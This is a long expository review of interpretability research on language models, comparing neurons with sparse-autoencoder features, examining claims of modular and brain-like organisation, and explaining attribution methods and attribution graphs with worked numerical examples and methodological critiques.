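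Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used them to trace how models produce particular outputs.

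In October 2026, Cammarata, of Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. A neuron may look like an arbitrary mixture because it has gradually extended its original job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

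Cammarata points out that the 90% figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide the detailed measurements, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They report three main results:

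- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- A language model that read a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with predictions based on its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off.

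The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a label can score 95% against random passages and still have a precision of only 2% if the unit is rarely active, as in the earlier search example. The 73% is stronger evidence because it comes from testing what the neuron does in the model. When other researchers replaced transcoder features with values predicted from the features' labels, the result was no better than replacing the MLP's output with zeros. But they replaced many features at once and included weak activations, so comparing the two results doesn't establish that neurons are easier to describe than learned features.

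inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenges the first result. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, out of their count. Including it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. The reply also tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is about 4,600 for each of the largest model's 62 layers, whereas SAEs typically use tens or hundreds of features at a layer. The comparison is rough, because SAEs often do more damage to the model's predictions, but it suggests that a complete account of a large model in terms of neurons would be very long.

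In a second reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results come from. Neurons may be easy to describe on familiar text but much harder on invented patterns, gibberish or prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, which is where people most need to predict its behaviour. The same objection applies to SAEs.

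Part of the disagreement comes from describing neurons by the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellows programme, looks at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Its automatic label, based on when it is active, doesn't mention John.

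Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one text and a different one in another, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. A fact may therefore be readable from neurons even if no single neuron represents it, just as several SAE features may represent one London borough.

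*Neurons Speak in Ranges* offers a compromise. It found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept respond to other concepts, but that different concepts tend to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. The useful unit would then be a range of a neuron's activation strength. Using ranges might make work with neurons more precise, but someone would again have to decide where one unit ends and the next begins.

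Neurons work well enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models with neurons about as well as with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though better than keyword or similarity search. Anyone proposing to train an SAE on an MLP should therefore show that it does better than the MLP's own neurons.

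The case for neurons is weaker against maps of the residual stream, such as the Claude dictionaries and Qwen-Scope. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The residual stream has to carry the combined output of many layers in a few thousand numbers. If this is right, researchers could use neurons to see what each MLP adds, but would still need something like an SAE to read the residual stream.

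## Testing whether the organisation is modular and shared

A model may organise its basic units into larger ones, whether those basic units are SAE features, neurons or something else. Researchers have proposed that the larger units are modules with separate functions, that different models develop similar maps, and that the organisation resembles that of human thought. These hypotheses are largely independent. Two models could place the same concepts close together without either having modules, and a model could have modules that do not resemble the brain's.

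### What would count as a module

Sorting things into groups doesn't show that the groups are natural. Suppose people's heights are spread evenly between 150 and 190 centimetres, and we divide the people into four groups, each covering 10 centimetres. Two people from the same group differ by 3.3 centimetres on average and two from different groups by 16.7, even though the data have no gaps. A clustering program would find similarly convincing groups among features that vary smoothly.

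If the groups are modules, each should also do a job that the others don't. Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations, in which, for example, damage to one brain area impairs language but spares arithmetic, and damage to another does the reverse. Researchers can run the same test on a language model by switching off one group at a time. Li and colleagues did not run this test on the lobes they found by grouping features that fire together.

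### Grouping features by their response to tasks

Sun and colleagues built NeuroCogMap, their atlas of Gemma 2 2B, from how SAE features respond to tasks. They used 5,683 conference papers on language models to compile a list of 45 capabilities, such as verification and causal reasoning, and the datasets that researchers use to test them. They ran questions and answers from these datasets through Gemma and recorded each feature's average activity in each sentence of the answers. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and covered all 26 layers, with about 426,000 features in total.

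They left out every feature that was active on 3% of the sentences or fewer, and then about half of the rest, which responded too evenly across sentences. The atlas therefore has no place for rare concepts. To sort the remaining features, they assigned each one to the group with the lowest cost:

cost = 1 − cos(z, μ) + 0.01·D

Here z is the feature's pattern of responses, μ is the group's average pattern, and D is the average distance in layers between the feature and the group's current members. Suppose a feature in layer 10 has a similarity of 0.80 with a group in layer 12 and 0.85 with a group in layer 20. The totals are 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 for the first group and 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 for the second. The feature joins the first group because its total is lower, although the second group matches the feature's responses better.

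A parcel of cortex is a continuous patch of tissue, whereas NeuroCogMap's parcels are groups of features that can span many layers.

To choose the number of groups, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of 10 from 10 to 300 and scored each one:

score = 0.4·(tightness) + 0.3·(quality of the descriptions) + 0.3·(1 − redundancy)

Tightness is measured by comparing the clusters with those in unstructured data. A language model rated the descriptions for quality and checked them for redundancy. The score was highest at 270 clusters for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and at 240 for Llama 3.1 8B.

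The procedure would have selected some number of groups whether or not the features fall into natural ones. Before combining the three measures, Sun and colleagues rescaled each so that the worst candidate got 0 and the best got 1, which hides how much better the best candidate was. More than half of the score depends on ratings of how well a language model could describe the groups. They say they used these ratings only to choose a level of detail, not to validate the atlas. So 270 is best read as the map's resolution rather than a count of Gemma's functional parts.

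The groups are fairly stable when the clustering settings change. Comparing every pair of 16 settings gave an average overlap between matching groups of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 24 of the 120 comparisons, the settings differed only in the number of clustering steps, which made almost no difference. The other 96 averaged 0.73. All of the comparisons used the same SAEs, so they don't show whether SAEs trained with a different seed would give similar groups.

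### Which results could have failed

In one test of whether the groups are coherent, the researchers took the ten sentences on which each group was most active and used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar they were. Sentences from the same group had an average similarity of 0.638, compared with 0.433 for sentences from different groups. The researchers report the largest possible test statistic for 270 groups, which means every group passed.

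Few groups would be expected to fail this test, because a model produces similar activations for similar sentences, and so almost any set of features will be most active on sentences that resemble one another. Some of those sentences may also come from the same dataset and share its format. Testing random groups of the same size would show how much the clustering adds, but this comparison did not include them.

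A later test did include random groups. A language model read the groups' descriptions and predicted which groups would be most active on examples from 40 new datasets. It predicted better with the atlas than with random groups, groups of neurons or keywords alone. The atlas could have failed this test, so the result is informative, but the predictions were weak. Their correlation with the actual activity was 0.27 in Llama (0.17 for the best baseline) and 0.21 in Gemma 2 9B (0.15 for the best baseline). The atlas's correlations account for only about 4% to 7% of the variation.

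The intervention tests are harder to interpret. To steer a group, Sun and colleagues added the decoder directions of all its features together, each scaled to a fraction of that feature's maximum strength. Ordinary text probably never activates a whole group at once. The researchers checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the group's description. When they tried several strengths, they counted only the best result, and they excluded answers that didn't change. If each of four strengths had an independent 50% chance of moving the answer closer by luck, at least one would do so about 94% of the time. Results at different strengths are related, so the bias from picking the best result is probably smaller, but scoring the steered answers against mismatched descriptions would be a useful control.

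They also tested whether particular groups support particular capabilities. In Llama, suppressing the group most strongly linked to a capability lowered the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens by 1.08, compared with 0.17 for an unrelated group. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of a correct token fell by 66% and 16% respectively. However, one criterion for linking a group to a capability was that steering the group changed the probability of the right answers. If the linking and the test used the same examples, part of the difference came from how the groups were selected. In the reverse test, which compared linked and unrelated capabilities, three of the six comparisons in Llama and Gemma 2 9B were not significant.

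### The four-level hierarchy

The hierarchy has even less independent support. Sun and colleagues chose its four levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application) rather than discovering them, and assigned the 45 capabilities to them. They were inspired by Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to rank learning goals by complexity.

As evidence for these levels, the researchers found that the groups linked to a level had descriptions more similar to that level's description than to those of the other levels. But they had used the same text-embedding model to link groups to capabilities by the similarity of their descriptions. A group linked to a perception capability would therefore tend to have a description that sounds like perception.

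A separate experiment tested whether simpler skills help with more complex ones. The researchers trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Some models practised only two-step questions, such as who was born on the same day as a particular person. Others also practised one-step questions, such as when that person was born. These models did better on the two-step questions, even with the same total number of examples. The result could have contradicted the hypothesis, but it concerns how new models learn, and the experiment involved neither Gemma nor any of the 270 groups.

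### Tracing failures to groups

Sun and colleagues also compared the groups' activity in true and false answers. A group labelled "Country Identification" was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but more active in true answers on NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions. They conclude that hallucination has two causes, too little checking of what the model retrieves and poor coordination of the retrieval. A simpler possible explanation is that false answers mention countries more often than true ones on TruthfulQA and less often on NQ-Open. Comparing true and false answers on the same topics would help to decide between these explanations.

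Classifiers built from the groups detected some failures very well, but the map may not be why. For social bias in Gemma 2 2B, the map-based classifier scored 1.000, where guessing scores 0.5, but a plain classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.999. For hallucination, the map-based classifier beat the plain one, averaging 0.68 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.84 in Gemma 2 9B.

Steering had one large success, raising the share of harmful requests that Gemma 2 2B refused on one test from 38.3% to 98.6%. In Llama, the share rose from 72.4% to 79.8% on the same test. These results don't show whether steering also made the models refuse harmless requests, as any intervention that made them more reluctant in general would.

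### Modules made of neurons

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested modularity in the MLP neurons of six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, without using an SAE. They used 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

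Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To estimate how much each neuron matters, the researchers used attribution patching:

attribution = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the change in the model's preference for the right answer when the neuron's value rises slightly. If a neuron has a value of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that drops from 5 to 1 but has no effect on the choice of verb has an attribution of zero.

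They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. For two tasks with 2,000 neurons each, these averages correspond to about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains, whereas random sets would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would predict, but even tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their most important neurons.

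Han and colleagues then replaced the values of neurons important for one task while the model answered questions from another task. The new values were those the neurons would have had on the alternative version of each question. Averaged over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. In one model, Qwen2.5 32B, they repeated the test with the neurons set to their average values.

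| Domain of the neurons | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on other domains | The same two drops with average values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 and 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 and 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 and 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 and 0.6 |

Using average values produces smaller drops because it only removes information, whereas using values from the alternative question pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The contrast between domains remains, but the effects on physical and social reasoning are small. In the main test across six models, the contrast for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

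The separation also depends on how many neurons one counts. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. These models are therefore modular to a degree, most clearly among the most important neurons.

### Could the tasks have produced the modules?

Questions about people's feelings use different words from questions about floating objects, so a model might appear modular just because the prompts differ. To check this, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and compared the clusters with the four domains. The agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while clusters based on prompt similarity scored at most 0.39. Although arithmetic problems in symbols look very different from those in words, the two also used many of the same neurons.

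Similar prompts still explain part of the pattern. When the researchers controlled for prompt similarity using sentence embeddings, being in the same domain raised overlap by 0.14 standard deviations. With three cruder measures of similarity, the increase was between 0.38 and 0.47. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two worked examples before the question, so some of the overlap may come from following the template.

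As another control, they ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the rest but showed little separation between types of reasoning, so the datasets alone don't produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 tends to prefer the same answer for both versions of a reasoning question, so the neurons identified as important for these tasks may be mostly noise. A model that could solve the tasks but had a different organisation would be a better comparison, though nobody knows how to make one.

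The choice of tasks also matters, because researchers who pick tasks from four distinct areas are likely to find four clusters. Tasks that combine areas, such as working out from two people's conversation which of their boxes is heavier, would show whether the boundaries are sharp.

Even with these doubts, this result is much better evidence for modules than the NeuroCogMap results are. Han and colleagues set the domains before looking at the neurons, and the neurons for one task could have been useless for the other tasks in its domain. But the result doesn't validate NeuroCogMap's 270 groups, because it concerns neurons and four broad kinds of task, not how a model divides up its concepts within each kind.

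### Matching features between models

The universality hypothesis is that different models learn the same features. The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, because they all approach the same ideal description of the world. This second hypothesis doesn't require features to match one to one.

Researchers can match features between two models by running the same texts through both and pairing the features whose activity is most strongly correlated. They can also train a crosscoder on both models. They can't match features by comparing their directions, because a direction in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers and one in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so the cosine similarity between them isn't defined.

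The share of features that match between two models means little without a baseline and a practical upper limit. Researchers can set the baseline by counting matches with random pairings, with a model that has random weights, and with word embeddings made from similar text. The upper limit is the agreement between two SAEs of the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features matched between two SAEs of the same Llama MLP, so a 25% match between different models would be impressive.

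Sun and colleagues matched their groups by description. For each group in one model, a text-embedding model picked five candidates in the other, and a language model then chose the one with the most similar function. They report that matched groups were much more likely than random ones to have the same or a similar meaning, but this is expected because the groups were matched by meaning. More usefully, they also found that the activity of a group in one model predicted the activity of its match in the other better than that of a random group. This could still reflect the topic of the text, since two groups that respond to medical questions will be active together even if the models process those questions differently.

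### How context moves concepts in different models

Researchers can also compare models without matching features, by comparing the relations between concepts in each model. For example, one model might place "dog" at (1, 0), "cat" at (0.8, 0.6) and "car" at (0, 1), while another places them at (0, 0, 2), (0, 1.2, 1.6) and (0, 2, 0). The dot product of any two words in the second model is four times their dot product in the first. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares these products for all pairs of words. It ignores rotation and overall scale, so it gives these two models the maximum score of 1.

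*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) applied CKA to 23 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7. Agreement between language models was significantly higher than their agreement with two sets of word embeddings based on co-occurrence. Agreement between language models also fell when the researchers randomly reassigned words to different prompts. The word statistics that simple embeddings capture therefore can't fully explain the similarity between models.

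The main question was whether context moves concepts in the same way in different models. Each model received a word in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and again in a prompt about, for example, the feelings it evokes. The displacement φ is the word's activation in the second prompt minus its activation in the first.

Context moved words in different directions. The most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation among about 1,000 words. Concrete words tended to move in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less.

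To test whether this pattern carries over between models, Hu and colleagues used similarities in one model to predict displacements in another:

predicted φ(w) = (s₁·φ(w₁) + s₂·φ(w₂) + …) / (|s₁| + |s₂| + …)

The displacements φ(w₁), φ(w₂) and so on come from the second model, and each weight s is the similarity in the first model between the displacement of w and that of the other word. For example, if the displacement of "grief" in Qwen has a similarity of 0.9 to that of "sorrow" and 0.1 to that of "brick", the prediction for "grief" in Llama is 0.9 times Llama's displacement for "sorrow" plus 0.1 times its displacement for "brick".

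Predictions from Qwen2.5 7B were better than chance for Llama, Ministral and Gemma models, while predictions with shuffled weights or random vectors were close to useless. These baselines are easy to beat because they remove all information about which words are alike. A list of synonyms might also predict that "grief" will move like "sorrow". A comparison with weights from word embeddings would show whether Qwen's displacements add anything beyond word similarity.

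The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that better models agree more. A model's agreement with Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest in the set, correlated at 0.78 with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and at only 0.31 with its size. But several of the high scorers were other Qwen2.5 models, and several of the low scorers were older models trained on less text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate capability from the quality of the training data. The models are not fully independent either, since Mistral made the three Ministral models by shrinking and retraining Mistral Small 3.1, whose predecessor is also in the set.

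These results support universality in how models relate concepts, at least among models trained largely on English text, but they don't show that models share a dictionary of features. Two models could have identical tables of similarities while the SAEs trained on them learned different features, as even SAEs trained on the same model do.

### Predicting brain responses from sparse features

To compare a language model with the brain, researchers usually build an encoding model. They give people and the language model the same text, fit a linear rule that predicts the brain's responses from the model's activations, and test the rule on new text. Critics often complain that this relates one black box to another.

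In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to interpret people's brain responses to sentences using labelled SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Eight people heard each of 200 varied sentences three times in a powerful brain scanner. The researchers also included surprisal, the model's average next-token loss on a sentence. Sentences with unexpected words have high surprisal and tend to be harder for people to process.

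For each voxel, a small piece of the brain image, an automatic procedure selected the most useful features, 18 on average. These predicted the responses about as well as all 2,304 numbers in Gemma's activations. Surprisal alone did as well as the full set of features in voxels that respond to difficult sentences, but the features significantly improved predictions in voxels that respond to abstract or concrete content. For example, the procedure selected a feature for scenes and locations in 156 of the 160 voxels that respond to abstract content, presumably because it predicted a weaker response.

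The labels also show that part of the agreement between Gemma and the brain has a less interesting source, sentence length. Two of the frequently selected features are active on the first token of every text. Lepori and colleagues averaged features over the tokens of a sentence, so these two measured its length. Nobody would have noticed this with ordinary activations.

The SAE was a Matryoshka SAE, which learns features in stages. The early features have to reconstruct the activation roughly by themselves, so they tend to be general, and later ones fill in details. The early features predicted brain responses best. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign of a deeper correspondence, because the match doesn't depend on obscure details of Gemma. One would also expect this result with only 200 sentences, since a specialised feature may be active on very few of them.

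Sun and colleagues used brain recordings from eight people listening to long autobiographical stories. The activity of their 270 groups of features predicted responses in language-related areas with a correlation of 0.407 (about 17% of the variation), compared with 0.367 (about 13%) for the best version of Gemma's ordinary activations. The improvement may come from the small number of predictors, which they present as an advantage, because a rule with 270 inputs is less likely to fit noise than one with 2,304. Testing 270 random groups of features, or the 270 main axes of Gemma's activations, would show whether the atlas itself matters.

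The researchers also compared written descriptions of each brain area's function with those of the groups that best predicted it, and the functions were usually similar. But when they compared the pattern of similarities among brain areas with the pattern among the matching groups, only two of six comparisons were significant.

### Good prediction without a shared mechanism

One system's behaviour can predict another's even if the two work differently. Ice cream sales predict how many people go swimming because both depend on the weather. Similarly, language models and brains that process the same story both respond to its topics, word frequencies and sentence lengths. A linear rule with hundreds of adjustable weights can use any of these shared responses to predict one from the other, and the sentence-length features show that this does happen.

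Interventions give better evidence of a similar organisation. Removing language neurons from Qwen2.5 32B introduced grammatical errors into its answer to a physics question but left the physics correct. When physical-reasoning neurons were removed instead, the physics was wrong and the grammar stayed intact. Han and colleagues compare these results with brain injuries that impair language but spare formal reasoning. They infer that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, much as biologists infer that wings are useful because birds and bats evolved them separately.

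Language models learned from text that people wrote, and that text may reflect divisions in human thinking, so any similarity between a model's organisation and the brain's may not have arisen independently. The comparison also depends on assigning tasks to the right brain networks, and Han and colleagues note that nobody has tested many of their tasks in a brain scanner.

Even if a person and a language model divide labour among modules in the same way, the matching modules may do different things. Sun and colleagues give the example of a memory test. A person has to store the information and recall it later, but a language model may have it in the text it is processing and only need to look it up. Both could still have a "memory" module that is active during the test, and damaging either one could cause the same errors.

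## Explaining a single answer

Modules and hierarchies describe how a model works in general. To explain a particular answer, a researcher has to find out which features produced it on a particular text. Suppose that a model continues "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". Hundreds of features may be active on each token, and most of them would be active whatever the answer was. A researcher can look for the ones that mattered in five steps:

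1. Choose the output to explain and a rival output. Asking why the model preferred Sacramento to Albany brings out what settled the choice of state. Asking why it preferred Sacramento to the average token also brings in whatever made it name a city at all.
2. Estimate how much each active feature contributed to the preference. This estimate is the feature's attribution.
3. Switch off the features with the largest attributions, one at a time, and measure how the preference changes.
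4. Repeat the analysis on related prompts, where some of the same features should matter and others should not.
5. Report what remains unexplained, including the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild and any prompts on which the method found nothing useful.

### Estimating each feature's contribution

Templeton and colleagues calculate the attribution of feature i as

attributionᵢ = (g · dᵢ) × fᵢ

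where fᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The gradient, g, is a list with one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the score for Sacramento minus the score for Albany would change if that number rose slightly.

For example, suppose that activations have two numbers and g = (0.4, 0.3).

| Feature | Strength | Decoder direction | g · d | Attribution |
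|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 10 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| California | 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New York | 1 | (−1, 0) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The punctuation feature is the most active, but its direction has no effect on the choice between Sacramento and Albany. Switching off the California feature should lower the score difference by 1.0, which would reduce the odds of Sacramento over Albany by 63%. The New York feature favours Albany. Han and colleagues used the same formula for neurons, but with the value on the alternative prompt where we use zero.

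Attribution is much faster than ablation. One run of the model and one gradient calculation give the attributions of all the features, while ablation needs a separate run for each feature at each token. With 200 active features on each of 15 tokens, ablation would take 3,000 runs.

Attribution is fast, but it assumes a straight-line relationship between a feature's strength and its effect. Suppose a later layer's response to the California feature grows until the feature's strength reaches 1, then stays constant. At a strength of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although switching the feature off would remove its whole effect. In their case studies, Templeton and colleagues also ablated every active feature, and the results had a correlation of 0.8 with the attributions. Attribution is therefore accurate enough to help choose which features to ablate, but it can't replace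 the ablation.

### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

Templeton and colleagues applied this method to the Kobe Bryant prompt in Claude 3 Sonnet, using the dictionary of a million features. They chose Albany as the rival because it was the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. The top five by attribution were the same features in a different order.

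Looking at the most active features would not have revealed these steps. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the largest attributions.

The California feature might have mattered only because the text was about someone who played there. To check this, the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the expected answer is Boston). The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to find the state.

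This control makes the explanation much more convincing, but Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other rival tokens, the leading features sometimes concerned trivia questions or geography in general. The researchers suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city and away from an uninformative continuation, such as repeating that it is the capital of the state where Bryant played. On some other prompts, the leading features represented only the input or the output, perhaps because the interesting steps happened in layers the SAE did not cover.

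Even in the successful example, all five features come from one layer, so they don't show whether the Lakers feature led to the California feature or whether Bryant's name activated both directly. Determining that requires features from many layers and a measure of how they affect one another.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to draw these connections for a single prompt. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLPs at once. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. They trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and up to 10 million on an 18-layer research model.

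Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded very easy tokens, but a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is still a poor basis for explaining the original.

The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, and keep the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed at their original values. The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. It also makes the direct effects between features linear, so the input to a feature is a simple sum over earlier features and tokens:

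input to feature t = a₁·w₁ₜ + a₂·w₂ₜ + … + corrections

Here a₁ is the strength of the first earlier feature and w₁ₜ is the weight of its connection to t. Each term becomes an arrow in an attribution graph. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" gets 3 units of input from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for naming a capital, and 1 from the corrections. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no labels or incoming arrows, so a sixth of this feature's input is unexplained.

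These gaps compound along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each of three steps, a researcher can trace only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore report both the share of inputs that don't come from error nodes and the share of influence they can trace back to the prompt. In one example, these were 0.80 and 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the first was almost the same, at 0.78, but the second fell to 0.37.

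A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. The researchers prune it by removing the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers manually group features with similar roles. For example, in a prompt asking for an acronym, three features responded to different uses of "digital", but only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the answer.

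### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have first worked out that the state is Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

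The researchers tested the route through Texas by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the route, because general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce California's capital.

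Graphs can also reveal steps that are hard to guess from the output. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers could change the final word by suppressing these features and adding one for "green", but only at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

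Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws these graphs for open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture in a graph, and longer to test it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the interpretation of graphs made of MLP neurons. Its program groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output, and language models then describe each group. For eight groups that people had chosen in advance, the automatic descriptions predicted the relevant input tokens about as well as an expert's descriptions did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and predicted effects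 on the output better (0.81 and 0.65). However, the program had an advantage because it wrote 20 descriptions of each kind and kept the one with the highest score. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates the labelling.

Arora and colleagues tested their groups on the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, which gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group for capital cities made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4%. Switching off the group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both changes fit the two-step account, but "Austin" was still the most likely answer in the second test, so the model had other ways of reaching it. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off individually.

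### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One limitation of the graphs is that they treat attention as fixed. Claude completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if the previous sentence mentioned an Aunt Sally. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part. Similarly, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but doesn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct.

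Error nodes can also hide the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this.

A feature may also matter because it is inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer. These seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph of active features doesn't show this suppression. Researchers discovered it by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

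Results from one prompt may not apply to another, because large dictionaries split concepts into narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

### Readable explanations that are wrong

Any such explanation can be plausible but incomplete or wrong for the case at hand. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Based on examples in ordinary text, they first thought it was a feature for sums ending in 5. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59 = 95, but the feature would be active for 32 + 63 = 95 only if it responded to sums ending in 5 in general.

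The researchers could correct this mistake because they tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For most subjects, nobody can list every relevant input. They ask how much worse their labels must be for the many similar features involved in refusing a request.

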